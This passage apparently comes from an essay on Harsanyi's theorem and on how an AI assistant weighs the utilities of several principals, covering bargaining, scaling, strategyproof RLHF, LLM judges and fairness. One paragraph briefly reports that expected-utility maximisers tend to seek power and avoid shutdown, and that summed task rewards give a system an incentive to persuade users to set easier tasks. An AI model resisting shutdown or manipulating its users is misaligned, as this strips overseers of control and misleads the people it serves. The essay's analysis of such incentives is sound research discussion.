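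Even when the weights are unique, they depend on the arbitrary units of the utilities. Multiplying Ben's utilities by 10 cuts his weight to a tenth and changes none of the assistant's choices. The theorem doesn't determine how large the weights should be.

### Weights for a single policy

Critch and Russell use a related result, the Polytope Lemma, which is easy to confuse with Harsanyi's theorem. The lemma shows that any given Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities, and it assumes nothing about the system's preferences.

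The lemma assumes that the system can randomise. At the start, it can choose among several policies with any probabilities and then follow the chosen one to the end. Each principal's expected utility from this mixture is the average of their expected utilities from the separate policies, weighted by those probabilities. The pairs of expected utilities that the system can achieve for two principals therefore form a convex set, meaning that the set contains the line segment between any two of its points.

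For Ana and Ben, this set is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The split, at (0.4, 0.4), lies inside it. For any Pareto-optimal policy, the points that would be better for both principals form a second convex set, which doesn't overlap the first. A straight line through the policy's point therefore separates the two sets, and its slope gives the weights. In the triangle, the Pareto-optimal policies all lie on the edge from (1, 0) to (0, 1). For any point strictly between those corners, the line runs along that edge, so the weights are equal. A coin that Ana wins 70% of the time and a fair coin both maximise the equally weighted sum, so the weights don't determine which one the assistant should use.

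The weights in the lemma are specific to one policy and one set of options, so a system can always choose a Pareto-optimal policy without maximising the same weighted sum each time. The Nash bargaining rule, for example, maximises the product of the principals' gains over what they would get without an agreement. If Ana and Ben would otherwise get nothing, the rule selects a fair coin toss for the slot, making the product of their expected gains 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

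Suppose that on the next evening Ben's job benefits less from the computer, so the whole slot is worth only 0.5 to him. The rule tosses a fair coin again, which gives Ana an expected utility of 0.5 and Ben 0.25. This policy is also Pareto-optimal, but it maximises a weighted sum only if Ben's weight is twice Ana's. With the first evening's equal weights, the assistant would give Ana the whole slot. No single pair of weights fits both evenings, so Harsanyi's theorem does not cover the rule, although each of the rule's choices satisfies the lemma.

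Critch and Russell state the lemma as an equivalence and allow weights of zero, which makes it slightly too strong in one direction. Suppose Ana's job leaves a few minutes at the end of the slot, which are worth 0.1 to Ben. If the assistant gives Ben a weight of zero, its weighted sum is the same whether he gets those minutes or they go to waste. Wasting them therefore maximises the sum but isn't Pareto-optimal. This can't happen if both weights are strictly positive, because any improvement for one principal that leaves the other no worse off raises the sum.

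Che, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Pareto Optima*, work out exactly how Pareto optimality relates to maximising a weighted sum. Every Pareto-optimal point of a closed convex set maximises some sum with non-negative weights, and every point that maximises a sum with strictly positive weights is Pareto-optimal. Neither converse holds in general. For example, if the achievable set were a quarter of a disc with its corner at (0, 0), the point (1, 0) would be Pareto-optimal, but any positive weight on Ben would move the best point away from it.

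Their solution is to maximise in stages. The first stage may give some principals no weight, each later stage chooses among the options that tied in the previous one, and the last stage gives everyone a positive weight. With the spare minutes, the assistant would first do the best it can for Ana and then give Ben whatever is left. When the set has flat sides and finitely many corners, as in Critch and Russell's setting, a single stage with strictly positive weights is enough. Critch and Russell's equivalence is therefore correct if we replace "non-negative" with "strictly positive".

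### Small violations

*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2026) proves that *W* is still close to a weighted sum of the principals' utilities when the Pareto premise fails only slightly. Suppose that whenever no principal prefers option B to option A, the system's utility for B exceeds its utility for A by at most ε. Then some weighted sum of the principals' utilities, with non-negative weights and an added constant, differs from *W* by at most ε/2 for every lottery. The converse also holds.

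For example, the assistant with the equality bonus commits its worst violation when it values the split 0.3 more than a lottery that gives the slot to Ana or Ben with probability 0.4 each and otherwise leaves it unused, even though both of them are indifferent between the two. So ε is 0.3. The closest weighted sum is Ana's utility plus Ben's plus 0.15, which is 0.15 below the assistant's utility for the split and 0.15 above it for every other outcome. Nascimento shows that when there are finitely many outcomes, the distance to the nearest such sum is exactly half the worst violation, so no other weights would do better here.

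A small distance doesn't guarantee the same choices. The assistant still picks the split, which the nearest sum ranks below the other three options. But the bound ensures that the assistant's choice scores at most ε below the best available option on the nearest sum, and here it scores 0.2 below.

The size of ε depends on the units of the system's own utility, *W*. Multiplying *W* by 10 raises the worst violation from 0.3 to 3, while changing the principals' units has no effect. A violation of 0.3 is considerable when the scale runs from 0 to 1.1, and if ε were as large as that range, the condition would exclude nothing. The approximate version of strict Pareto also doesn't guarantee strictly positive weights, for which Nascimento needs a stronger condition, so a system could satisfy it and be close to a weighted sum that ignores one of its principals.

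### Must the system itself maximise expected utility?

The theorem also assumes that the AI system satisfies the vNM axioms, and the Pareto condition gives no reason to accept this. The Nash rule never ranks an option above one that everyone prefers to it, yet it doesn't maximise a fixed sum. It violates independence, as Peitler and Schlag show for this rule and for others that treat the parties symmetrically. The rule ranks the coin toss above giving the slot to Ana. The toss differs only by giving the slot to Ben half of the time, so by independence the rule should rank Ben above Ana. But the rule also ranks the toss above giving the slot to Ben, so by the same reasoning it should rank Ana above Ben.

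The forum post's warning about choices that everyone rejects therefore applies only to systems that already satisfy the axioms. According to the post, people widely agree that any rational agent must satisfy them. The usual argument for this is the money pump. Suppose an assistant prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will give up a little computing time for each exchange it prefers. Someone can offer it a series of exchanges that leaves it with the option it started with and less computing time. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, Gustafsson gives the most extensive version of the argument. He uses a money pump to argue for completeness and then builds on it to derive the other three axioms.

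One commenter on the forum post raised a bargaining problem in which two agents want to use the universe for different purposes, and each has a 30% chance of winning if they fight. A shared AI system that leaves neither of them worse off than fighting must prefer an even lottery to giving either of them everything, which violates independence. Someone else proposed that the agents toss a coin to decide which expected-utility maximiser to build. The commenter replied that the agents would then have to find a fair outcome entirely by themselves, and that the system would not reflect what they jointly wanted. Ana and Ben could likewise toss a coin once to decide who gets the slot for the whole year.

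Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attack the premise more broadly by denying that rationality requires complete preferences. Suppose an assistant neither prefers giving the slot to Ana or to Ben nor is indifferent between them. It might exchange "Ana, starting at once" for "Ben", and then "Ben" for "Ana, starting an hour late", which is worse than what it had at first. They cite Elliott Thornley's answer to this money pump, which is that the agent can refuse any option worse than one it has already turned down. The assistant would then refuse the late start because it had given up the prompt one, and nobody could exploit it.

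This seems a good reply to the argument for completeness, but it doesn't rule out weighted sums. Mongin and Pivato mention work by Danan, Gajdos and Tallon that uses sets of utility functions to extend Harsanyi's theorem to incomplete preferences. An assistant with incomplete preferences might rank one option above another only if that option scores higher under every ratio of weights between 1:2 and 2:1. It would rank the toss above the split, but it would not rank giving the slot to Ana against giving it to Ben. If it had to give the slot to one of them, it would need another rule.

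A more practical objection is that maximising expected utility can be too hard to compute. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Modibo Camara, who shows that for a large class of utility functions no efficient procedure makes choices that satisfy the axioms. A system must then either maximise approximately, or satisfy the axioms and give up on coming close to the best result for its original utility function. This is a good reason not to expect a real scheduler to satisfy the theorem exactly, but it is a weaker objection to using a weighted sum as the target that the scheduler approximates.

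They also argue that the theory predicts very little about what a system will do, because almost any behaviour, including doing nothing, maximises some utility function. That is true of a single agent whose utility function is unknown, but the Pareto condition ties the assistant to Ana's and Ben's utilities. An assistant that always leaves the slot unused maximises some utility function, but not any weighted sum of Ana's and Ben's utilities that gives both a positive weight.

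For safety reasons, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would prefer AI systems that work as tools, with coherent preferences within each task but none between tasks. Researchers have shown that, for a wide range of utility functions, expected-utility maximisers seek power and avoid being shut down. Giving a system a separate reward for each task doesn't solve the problem if the system adds those rewards together, because it then has an incentive to persuade its users to set it easier tasks. The system that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose would compare courses of action only when they involve the same tasks at the same times. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

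Harsanyi's theorem can still apply inside each task, but the weights may differ from one task to the next, which can leave everyone worse off than necessary. Suppose one tool handles the first evening and another the second, when the slot is worth only 0.5 to Ben. Both tools use the Nash rule and toss a fair coin. If utilities add up across evenings, Ana expects 1 in total and Ben expects 0.75. They would both do better if Ana got the slot on the second evening and Ben had an 85% chance of it on the first, which would give her 1.15 and him 0.85. Neither tool can find this improvement, because doing so requires comparing the two evenings. The office can avoid the loss by giving both tools the same positive weights, or by having someone plan the evenings together.

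## Where the weights come from

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, because tripling Ana's utilities and dividing her weight by three leaves the weighted sum the same. We can write any weighted sum with equal weights by choosing suitable units for each principal, so "everybody has a weight of 1" means nothing until somebody has fixed the units.

According to Mongin and Pivato, Harsanyi recognised the problem in 1955, when he pointed out that each observer would use a different set of utility functions and therefore different weights. In the 1970s he proposed choosing the functions so that the weights are equal. Mongin and Pivato object that nothing in the theorem justifies this step, and they prefer his earlier view.

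Two managers can therefore satisfy every premise of the theorem and still give the office assistant different weights. One weights Ana and Ben equally in the units of the original table, while the other gives Ben three times Ana's weight. To call the second manager unfair, we have to compare Ana's gains with Ben's, and that comparison depends on what their utilities measure.

### Whether utility measures welfare

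Ana prefers the coin toss to half a slot, so on her vNM scale the step from half a slot to a whole one (0.6) is larger than the step from nothing to half (0.4). According to Sen's 1969 objection, this doesn't mean that the second half of the slot does her more good than the first. The square root of Ana's expected utility represents the same preferences, and on that scale half a slot is worth 0.63, so the first step is larger.

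Suppose the square root is the true measure of how well Ana and Ben fare. The split then gives a total welfare of 1.26, while the coin toss gives 1 whichever way it lands, so someone who wants to maximise total welfare would choose the split. Harsanyi's sum, with equal weights, adds up the squares of their welfare levels, which no classical utilitarian proposed. It ranks the toss higher because it is built from Ana's and Ben's preferences, and both like to gamble with their welfare.

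Many welfare economists accepted Sen's critique, especially after John Weymark surveyed the "Sen–Harsanyi debate" in 1991. Mongin and Pivato more cautiously treat it as a logical point about what the axioms guarantee. It doesn't show that utility fails to measure welfare or the strength of preferences, and critics who claim that utility fails to do so need evidence, such as experiments on risk. Economists have also proposed extra axioms that would give vNM utility this meaning, but each set needs its own justification. Even if all the extra axioms fail, part of Harsanyi's result still holds. The social ranking is still based on a sum of increasing functions of each person's welfare, so the trade-off between Ana and Ben doesn't depend on how a third colleague is doing.

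This is a good reply to the claim that vNM utility cannot measure welfare, but it helps little with setting the weights. Even if Ana's and Ben's functions each measure their own welfare perfectly, we still don't know how many of her units equal one of his.

### Scaling everyone from 0 to 1

The simplest way to fix the units is to give each principal's worst outcome a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1, then add the utilities. Economists call this relative utilitarianism, and Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens derived it from axioms in 1999. Under one of the axioms, preferences about a redundant alternative don't affect how the other alternatives are ranked. An alternative is redundant if some lottery over the others is exactly as good for everyone. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) adapts this axiom to principals with different beliefs.

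Peitler and Schlag give a simpler derivation. They start from the vNM axioms for the system, the Pareto condition, and anonymity, which means that swapping Ana's preferences with Ben's changes nothing. They then add two limits on the information the system may use. First, its ranking of the available options (the menu) may not depend on what people think of unavailable ones. Second, removing an option from the menu may not change the ranking of those that remain. No rule satisfies all five conditions.

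Peitler and Schlag use an example by David Pearce to show that the first limit is too strict. Four of five kindergarten children prefer *x* to *y*, but only because each of them gets 1,001 toys under *x* and 1,000 under *y*. The fifth child dies under *x* and is cured under *y*. If we also know how the first four would feel about dying themselves, we can see how little one extra toy matters to them. Peitler and Schlag relax one limit at a time by applying it only to alternatives that each person finds exactly as good as some lottery over the others. Relaxing the first limit leads to 0-to-1 scaling over all possible alternatives, and relaxing the second leads to scaling over the menu.

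The weights are equal because of symmetry. Giving the slot to Ana is best for her and worst for Ben, and giving it to Ben is the reverse. An anonymous system that also ignores the names of the options must be indifferent between the two, so one unit of Ana's scaled utility must count as much as one unit of Ben's. When the menu has no such pair of options, the proof adds one and later removes it.

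Scaling causes a problem when the set of options changes. Suppose the assistant could also delete Ana's files, which would be worth −4 to her and 0 to Ben. Ana's utilities now run from −4 to 1, so scaling adds 4 to each of her utilities and divides the result by 5.

| Option | Ana, unscaled | Ana, scaled | Ben, scaled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the slot to Ana | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Give the slot to Ben | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.8 |
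| Split the slot | 0.4 | 0.88 | 0.4 | 1.28 |
| Toss a fair coin for the slot | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Delete Ana's files | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Giving the slot to Ana previously tied with giving it to Ben at 1.0. Now giving it to Ben wins by 1.8 to 1.0, although nobody would choose to delete the files. In the original units, Ana's weight has fallen to a fifth of Ben's. The toss still beats the split, as the Pareto condition requires, so the damage is limited to questions where Ana and Ben disagree.

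Ana loses weight only because the menu includes a disaster for her, deleting her files, and none for Ben. Ben presumably has files too, and if the menu also includes deleting them, at −4 to him and 0 to Ana, the tie returns. A defender could say that the slot really is minor for Ana compared with her files, but the same would then be true for Ben.

Kenneth Arrow noticed in 1951 that adding or removing dominated options affects this kind of scaling, as *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes. The rule in that paper scales each person's utility over the Pareto-optimal options only. This restores the tie here, but the weights still change if the new option is Pareto-optimal. If deleting Ana's files freed enough space to be worth 1.1 to Ben, that option would be Pareto-optimal, and Ana's weight would fall again.

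Scaling over all possible alternatives removes the dependence on the menu, but then somebody has to decide which alternatives are possible. Peitler and Schlag criticise a related rule by Yves Sprumont because a planner could justify nearly any decision by handpicking the set of relevant outcomes. Their own rule is open to a milder version of this objection whenever the setting has no natural limits.

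Another option, equal variance, divides each principal's utilities by their standard deviation over a list of outcomes, so that everyone's utilities vary by the same amount. If the slot to Ana, the slot to Ben, the split and the deletion count equally, Ben's weight is about 4.8 times Ana's in the original units. Listing two equally bad ways of losing her files raises that ratio to 5.6. Giving the deletion a probability of only 1% lowers it to 1.5. So equal variance handles far-fetched disasters better than 0-to-1 scaling, provided somebody supplies reasonable probabilities for the outcomes.

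### Bargaining and comparisons between people

Bargaining theory starts from what each principal would have without an agreement. The Nash rule in effect weights each principal by one divided by their gain over that fallback, so Ben had twice Ana's weight on the evening when his gain was half hers.

Suppose Ana must give up an old computer, worth 0.4 to her, to join the shared system. If she wins the slot with probability *p*, the bargaining rule maximises (*p* − 0.4)(1 − *p*), so *p* is 0.7. A sum of 0-to-1 utilities ignores the old computer and might give Ben the slot, leaving Ana worse off than if she had not joined. Bargaining therefore suits parties who could walk away, such as companies considering a joint system. It suits an office less well, because it favours whoever needs the assistant least. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) shows that, if utilities are additive,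 assistants acting separately for the same people must all use the same weights to reach a Pareto-optimal result.

Money offers a more direct comparison. In an example from *Rational Bargaining* (2026), one person values an item at $100 and another at $50, and it seems reasonable to give it to the first. But willingness to pay also reflects wealth, and the result can depend on the unit. If Ana would pay $3 for an hour of computing and Ben only 50 cents, giving Ana an hour produces a larger gain than giving Ben $2 when we count in dollars, by 3 to 2. But Ben's gain is larger when we count in hours, because $2 is worth four hours to him and Ana gains only one. Peitler and Schlag use a similar example to show that consumer surplus, the usual money measure of consumers' welfare, isn't neutral between goods.

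They also show that the choice of method can reverse the result. In one example, a monopolist charges students $20 and adults $35, and a ban on separate prices would lead it to charge everyone $30. The ban raises total consumer surplus from $71,250 to $82,500, so it is better by the money measure. If free goods score 1 and buying nothing scores 0, the ban lowers each student's utility from 0.25 to 0.06 and raises each adult's from 0.25 to 0.33. With equal numbers of students and adults, the ban therefore lowers the sum of scaled utilities.

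Harsanyi's impartial observer compares people directly by imagining that she has an equal chance of being Ana, with Ana's preferences, or Ben, with his. If she thinks getting the slot would matter twice as much in Ben's position as in Ana's, Ben's weight is twice Ana's. Mongin and Pivato doubt that anyone can empathize this fully. They write that Alice can take on some features of Cleopatra or Shakespeare, but presumably not all of them. Different observers may also reach different answers, and the theorem does not determine which to use.

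A manager who knows that Ben has a deadline tonight needs much less empathy than that. In most offices, a rough comparison like this is probably more reliable than any formula, because it uses facts about the people that aren't in their preferences over lotteries. The manager should still write the weights down before seeing which option those weights lead to.

### Weights in two recent systems

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked 26 people from academic communities what a system for allocating donor hearts should achieve. Participants compared pairs of hypothetical results for the whole system, each described by six objectives, and could answer that a pair was too close to call. An algorithm chose each question based on earlier answers and needed about 40 questions per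 person. It then assigned each participant a set of weights on the objectives, and the researchers averaged the weights across participants.

The average weights were 0.37 for life years gained per donor, 0.28 for survival on the waiting list and 0.12 for the share of patients who receive a transplant within a year. The weights were smaller for the transplant rate among biologically disadvantaged patients (0.10), the transplant rate among socio-economically disadvantaged patients (0.09) and transport distance (0.04). On ten further questions per person, the fitted utilities predicted about 76% of answers exactly.

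These are weights on objectives, but averaging them also requires weights on people. Zilberstein and colleagues note that the average needs a common scale for everyone. The choice of scale affects the result. Suppose one participant cares only about life years, and another cares equally about life years and survival. If each person's weights must add up to 1, the average is 0.75 for life years and 0.25 for survival. If their squares must add up to 1, as in the study's formula, it is 0.71 and 0.29, because this scale gives more influence to people who divide their concern among several objectives.

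The researchers trained an allocation policy to maximise the averaged utility and tested it in a simulation based on US data from April to December 2019. The trained policy achieved 95% of the utility of an ideal policy with knowledge of the future, compared with 66% for the current US policy. A simple policy that always maximised predicted life years reached 92%. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require precise weights, although the trained policy served disadvantaged patients better than the simple one.

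In other systems, a language model sets the weights without anyone deciding on them. In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied models that score travel plans for groups of two to eight people. Developers use such scores as rewards for training other models. The researchers rewrote each of 60 plans in 55 ways that kept its content the same, for example by discussing the travellers in a different order. Three judge models then scored every version.

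For plans of medium or high quality, the variance of the scores across rewritings was almost twice as large with eight travellers as with two. In one case, changing only the order in which a plan discussed its three travellers raised its score from 3.5 to 5.5 out of 10. To isolate the weights, Zheng and colleagues asked one judge to state a weight and a satisfaction score for each traveller. With eight travellers, changes in the weights moved a plan's score by 14% of a standard deviation on average, and by 38% or more in one case in twenty.

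Shifts in the weights change the score more when some travellers are much happier than others. If one traveller's satisfaction is 9 and another's is 3, moving 0.05 of weight between them changes the score by 0.3, and if both are at 6, the score stays the same. But the shifting weights explained only 2 to 7% of the total variance. Most of the instability came from changes in the judge's estimates of how satisfied each traveller would be.

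Their remedy, DecompR, fixes the weights before the judge sees any plan and then scores each traveller's satisfaction separately. The weights depend on how hard each traveller is to please. A fixed formula adds up a traveller's firm requirements, softer wishes (at a discount) and conflicts with others to give a difficulty *d*ᵢ, and sets

*w*ᵢ = exp(*d*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*d*ⱼ/τ),

where a larger τ makes the weights more equal. In the paper's example, three travellers with difficulties of 5, 1 and 3 receive weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24 when τ is 2. A plan that satisfies them at 0.40, 0.95 and 0.80 scores 0.72 with equal weights but only 0.55 with these, because it neglects the traveller with the most requirements.

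Zheng and colleagues trained one planning model with DecompR and others with rival scoring methods, then compared the models on 650 new tasks. Group utility was 7.07 with DecompR and 6.50 with a judge that gave a single overall score. A measure of fairness was 48.1 before this training, and afterwards it was 49.8 with DecompR and 46.4 with the single score. The comparison doesn't show whether the formula for the weights caused DecompR's higher results, because the researchers didn't train a model with equal weights, which were about as stable in the scoring experiment.

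### Principals who exaggerate

DecompR's formula also gives travellers a reason to be demanding. If the easy-going second traveller in the example invents four firm requirements, her difficulty rises from 1 to 5 and her weight from 0.09 to 0.42. Under 0-to-1 scaling, Ana's best lie is to claim that she would mind losing her files no more than losing the slot. This removes the −4 from her scale and restores her tie with Ben, but it also makes the assistant underestimate the harm of deleting her files.

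A rule is strategyproof if no principal can do better by misreporting their preferences. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed that if people may have any preferences, a strategyproof rule that picks a single outcome from three or more almost always lets one fixed person decide. In 1977 Gibbard extended the analysis to rules that choose lotteries. The most relevant version here is Aanund Hylland's 1980 result for people who report vNM utilities. It shows that a strategyproof rule must be a random dictatorship if it always picks an outcome that everyone ranks first when there is one. A random dictatorship draws one principal, with probabilities fixed in advance, and does whatever that person likes best.

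For Ana and Ben, a random dictatorship with equal probabilities is the coin toss. If their jobs were easier to divide, so that half a slot was worth 0.9 to each, both would prefer the split to the toss, which gives each an expected value of only 0.5. The random dictatorship would still toss the coin, because the split is neither's first choice. Outside special cases, a system in which no principal can gain by lying about their preferences must sometimes reject an option that everyone prefers to the one it chooses, unless it lets one principal decide everything.

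*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies the same problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method of training language models. In RLHF, people called labelers compare pairs of responses, and training favours the kind they prefer. The paper considers methods that estimate each labeler's preferences separately and then combine them.

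In one of its examples, the first labeler values only one feature of a response and the second values only another. Response A has 0.5 of each feature, and response B has 0.75 of the first and none of the second. With honest reports, A wins with a total reported utility of 1 to B's 0.75. If the first labeler pretends to dislike the second feature as strongly as the second labeler likes it, their reports cancel out on that feature and B wins by 0.75 to 0.5. The first labeler's actual utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to 0. In the worst case, a single labeler can eliminate almost all of the group's welfare by misreporting.

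Strategyproof methods can also greatly reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with *k* labelers, any such method achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible welfare in the worst case. The proof treats training as an election and applies the earlier theorems. They imply that the method must either follow one labeler, whom all the others may oppose, or choose between two fixed options, which may be nearly worthless to everyone.

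They propose to relax the requirement slightly and use a median. If three labelers value a feature at 1, 2 and 3, the third can report 300 without moving the median. Their algorithm takes the median for each feature, allows for errors in the estimates, and chooses the policy with the best guaranteed result. A labeler's possible gain from lying shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons each person makes. The result assumes that the system can adjust each feature independently and that the median is close to the average when there are many labelers. The second assumption fails if a minority cares much more than the majority. If two thirds of the labelers value a feature at 1 and one third at −5, the median is 1 and the average is −1, however many labelers there are.

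Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, view random dictatorship more favourably. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of a response. This restricts the possible preferences, so the earlier theorems no longer apply in full. Other strategyproof rules become available, such as deciding each query by a suitable vote, but random dictatorship remains the simplest. A developer can implement it with a single model that answers with the right degree of randomness, which gives each person the same expected welfare as drawing a person for each query, exactly or as closely as desired.

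The worst case is again bad, because random dictatorship mostly follows the majority even when the majority's preference is mild and a small group intensely wants the opposite. Its share of the best possible welfare can then be arbitrarily small. Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't find this pattern in four sets of real choices (kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and responses from language models), and the losses there were limited. Still, some of the 2,387 people in the language-model data did worse than if the model had chosen at random, and this also happened when the model maximised total welfare. Guaranteeing each person a minimum prevents such harm by, in effect, increasing the weights of those who would otherwise fall below it, so the weights depend on which options are available.

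Ordinary RLHF, which pools all the labels without recording who gave them, is close to a random dictatorship. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, the trained model gives people the same expected welfare as picking a random labeler for each query and following that person's choice. If labelers always choose the response they prefer, this is strategyproof, unlike the methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues criticise, because labelers can't gain extra influence by exaggerating. The weights then depend on who is recruited to label. If Ana's department supplies 70% of the labels on every query, its weight is 0.7, whether or not anyone intended that.

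## Fair chances against fair outcomes

With equal weights, the office assistant is indifferent between giving the slot to Ana and tossing a coin for it, because each option gives a total of 1. Peter Diamond objected to this kind of indifference in 1967, on the grounds that only the toss gives someone in Ben's position a "fair shake".

Diamond's preference for the toss is consistent with ex ante Pareto, because Ana would rather have the slot outright. Like the Nash rule, the preference violates independence when the axiom is applied to the assistant's own preferences. If the assistant is indifferent between giving the slot to Ana and giving it to Ben, independence requires it to be indifferent between either of these and the coin toss. Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, show more generally that a preference for ex ante fairness must violate independence.

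Giving up independence may not be enough. Mongin and Pivato point out that the conflict remains under a much weaker condition, statewise dominance, which requires a system to prefer one option to another if the first has the better outcome in every state. With continuity, the system must also be indifferent between two options if their outcomes are equally good in every state. Whichever way the coin lands, one person gets the whole slot, and the assistant considers that exactly as good as Ana getting it. It must therefore be indifferent between flipping the coin and giving Ana the slot.

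The economist Mark Machina gave a domestic version of the example, in which a mother has one present and two children. She could give it to either child, but she prefers to draw lots. Machina thinks her preference is rationally defensible, even though expected utility theory can't account for it.

### Harsanyi's replies

Harsanyi answered in a 1975 paper on whether welfare economists have a special exemption from Bayesian rationality. He argued that anyone deciding for society should meet the ordinary standards of rational choice. Sen replied that this begs the question of what those standards are. Independence is plausible when the assistant chooses for Ana alone, because only one branch of a gamble will happen to her and the other then makes no difference to how well she does. But when the assistant gives Ana the slot without a gamble, Ben can reasonably complain that there was no branch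 in which he would have had it.

Harsanyi's other reply was that chance already decides who ends up in which position, through accidents of birth and personal history. He asked why an official's lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) discusses one of his examples, a policy of using genetic engineering to redistribute people's genes at random. Few people would think that better than leaving the genes where they are. Epstein and Segal agree that an artificial draw has no advantage over a natural one, but they deny that this makes draws worthless. A second draw adds nothing only if the natural one was fair. The office therefore has good reason not to hold a draw if the ticket numbers were already random, but this is a poor reason to give Ana the slot because she joined the company first.

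Another way to defend the sum is to describe the outcomes more fully. "Ana has the slot and Ben lost a fair draw" differs from "Ana has the slot and nobody considered Ben". If being passed over lowers Ben's utility by 0.1, giving Ana the slot totals only 0.9, so the toss has the higher total and every premise of the theorem still holds. But this works only if Ben minds being passed over. If the designers instead add a bonus for holding a draw, whatever Ben thinks, the assistant may toss the coin when both people would rather split the slot. The bonus for an even division caused a similar problem, making the assistant split the slot when both preferred the toss.

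A believer in Harsanyi's sum can also accept drawing lots as a guard against bias. After a ship sank in 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped throw passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge at his trial said the victims should have been chosen by lot, partly because no other method guards against partiality. An assistant whose estimates of utility may be biased towards Ana has the same reason to toss a coin when the totals are close.

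### A rule that prefers the coin

Epstein and Segal replace independence with two other conditions, both of which apply when the system is indifferent between two lotteries. Mixture symmetry, which is weaker than independence, requires the system to be indifferent between a mixture that gives the first lottery a one-third chance and the second a two-thirds chance, and a mixture that swaps those chances. Randomisation preference contradicts independence. It requires the system to strictly prefer an even mixture to either lottery if some principal prefers the first and another prefers the second.

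They keep strict Pareto, continuity and expected utility for each principal, and prove that the system must then rank lotteries by a quadratic function of the principals' expected utilities. With two principals treated alike, one such function is

*W* = *k*(*U*₁² + *U*₂²) + 2*U*₁*U*₂, with *k* at least 0 and below 1.

If *k* were 1, this formula would be the square of the total and would rank options the same way as Harsanyi's equally weighted sum. With *k* at 0.5, the coin toss scores 0.75, giving the slot to Ana scores 0.5, and the split scores 0.48. The assistant therefore strictly prefers the toss, as Diamond wanted, and it never overrules a unanimous preference.

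The function depends only on expected utilities, so inequality in the final result does not affect its value. If half a slot were worth exactly 0.5 to each person, the toss and the split would tie for any value of *k*, even though the toss always leaves someone with nothing.

Strong concern for equal prospects can also reduce total welfare. The forum post *Ex ante prioritarianism and negative-leaning utilitarianism do not override individual interests* defends giving extra weight to people whose expected utility is low. A commenter replied with an example of two people who both start at 100. In the first lottery, A gains 100 for certain and B gains nothing. In the second, there is a 0.4 probability that only A gains 50, a 0.4 probability that only B gains 50, and a 0.2 probability that nobody gains. A rule with enough concern for the person with worse prospects picks the second lottery, where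 each expects 120, over the first, where A expects 200 and B expects 100. The commenter called this perverse because every possible result of the second lottery has a lower total and a lower maximum, and leaves the worse-off person no better off. The post's author answered that B could fairly complain about the first lottery, and that over many repetitions the second would benefit both people by 20 on average. But if the choice did recur, using the first lottery and alternating who gains the 100 would benefit each person by 50 on average.

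### Equal outcomes against everyone's wishes

Someone who cares about the final distribution has the opposite complaint about the coin toss. The assistant can account for this concern by taking the square root of each person's utility before adding, so that a gain counts for more when it goes to someone who has little. The result depends on whether the assistant takes the square root before or after averaging over the coin's outcomes.

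| Option | Plain sum | Square roots of expected utilities | Expected sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the slot to Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Split the slot | 0.8 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Toss a fair coin for the slot | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |

The middle calculation is ex ante egalitarian because it assesses equality among the principals' prospects. The last calculation is ex post egalitarian because it assesses equality within each final outcome and then averages over outcomes. It ranks the split above the toss, although Ana and Ben both prefer the toss.

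The same conflict can arise when the loser of the toss still gets something, as an example from Mongin and Pivato shows. The first option gives one person a utility of 9 and the other 81, and a fair coin decides who gets which. The second gives them 25 and 64 in the same way. Each person expects 45 from the first option and 44.5 from the second, so both prefer the first. The ex post egalitarian adds the square roots of the utilities, so however the coin lands, the first option scores 3 + 9 = 12 and the second 5 + 8 = 13. The egalitarian therefore chooses the second option, against both people's preferences.

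The forum discussion describes an argument for doing so by the economist Marc Fleurbaey and the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve. Suppose one of two people will develop a severe impairment and the other a slight one, and nobody knows who will develop which. A doctor can give both a treatment that works only on the severe impairment, or one that works only on the slight impairment and brings a somewhat larger benefit. Each patient, thinking only of himself, would choose the treatment for the slight impairment. But a doctor with extra concern for the worse off would choose the treatment for the severe impairment if she knew who would develop it, whichever patient it was. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that she should therefore make the same choice without knowing.

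Her ignorance matters because the patients share it. Before anyone knows the outcome, both patients have the same reason to want the treatment for the slight impairment, but once they know, one of them no longer has that reason. The argument shows that the ex post egalitarian's view is consistent, but it gives Ana and Ben no reason to accept that view in place of their own, and an assistant acting on their behalf would need such a reason to follow it.

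The case is stronger for rare disasters. Mongin and Pivato report Adler and Chris Sanchirico's observation that the ex post criterion typically justifies spending more than the ex ante one on risks, such as terrorist attacks, that give everyone a small chance of harm but severely harm a few people. Adler and Sanchirico prefer the ex post criterion, and want policymakers to care about "the prospects for equity, not the equity of prospects". A scheduler that used this criterion would spend more on backups against a fault that will wipe out one user's files than any of its users would choose to spend.

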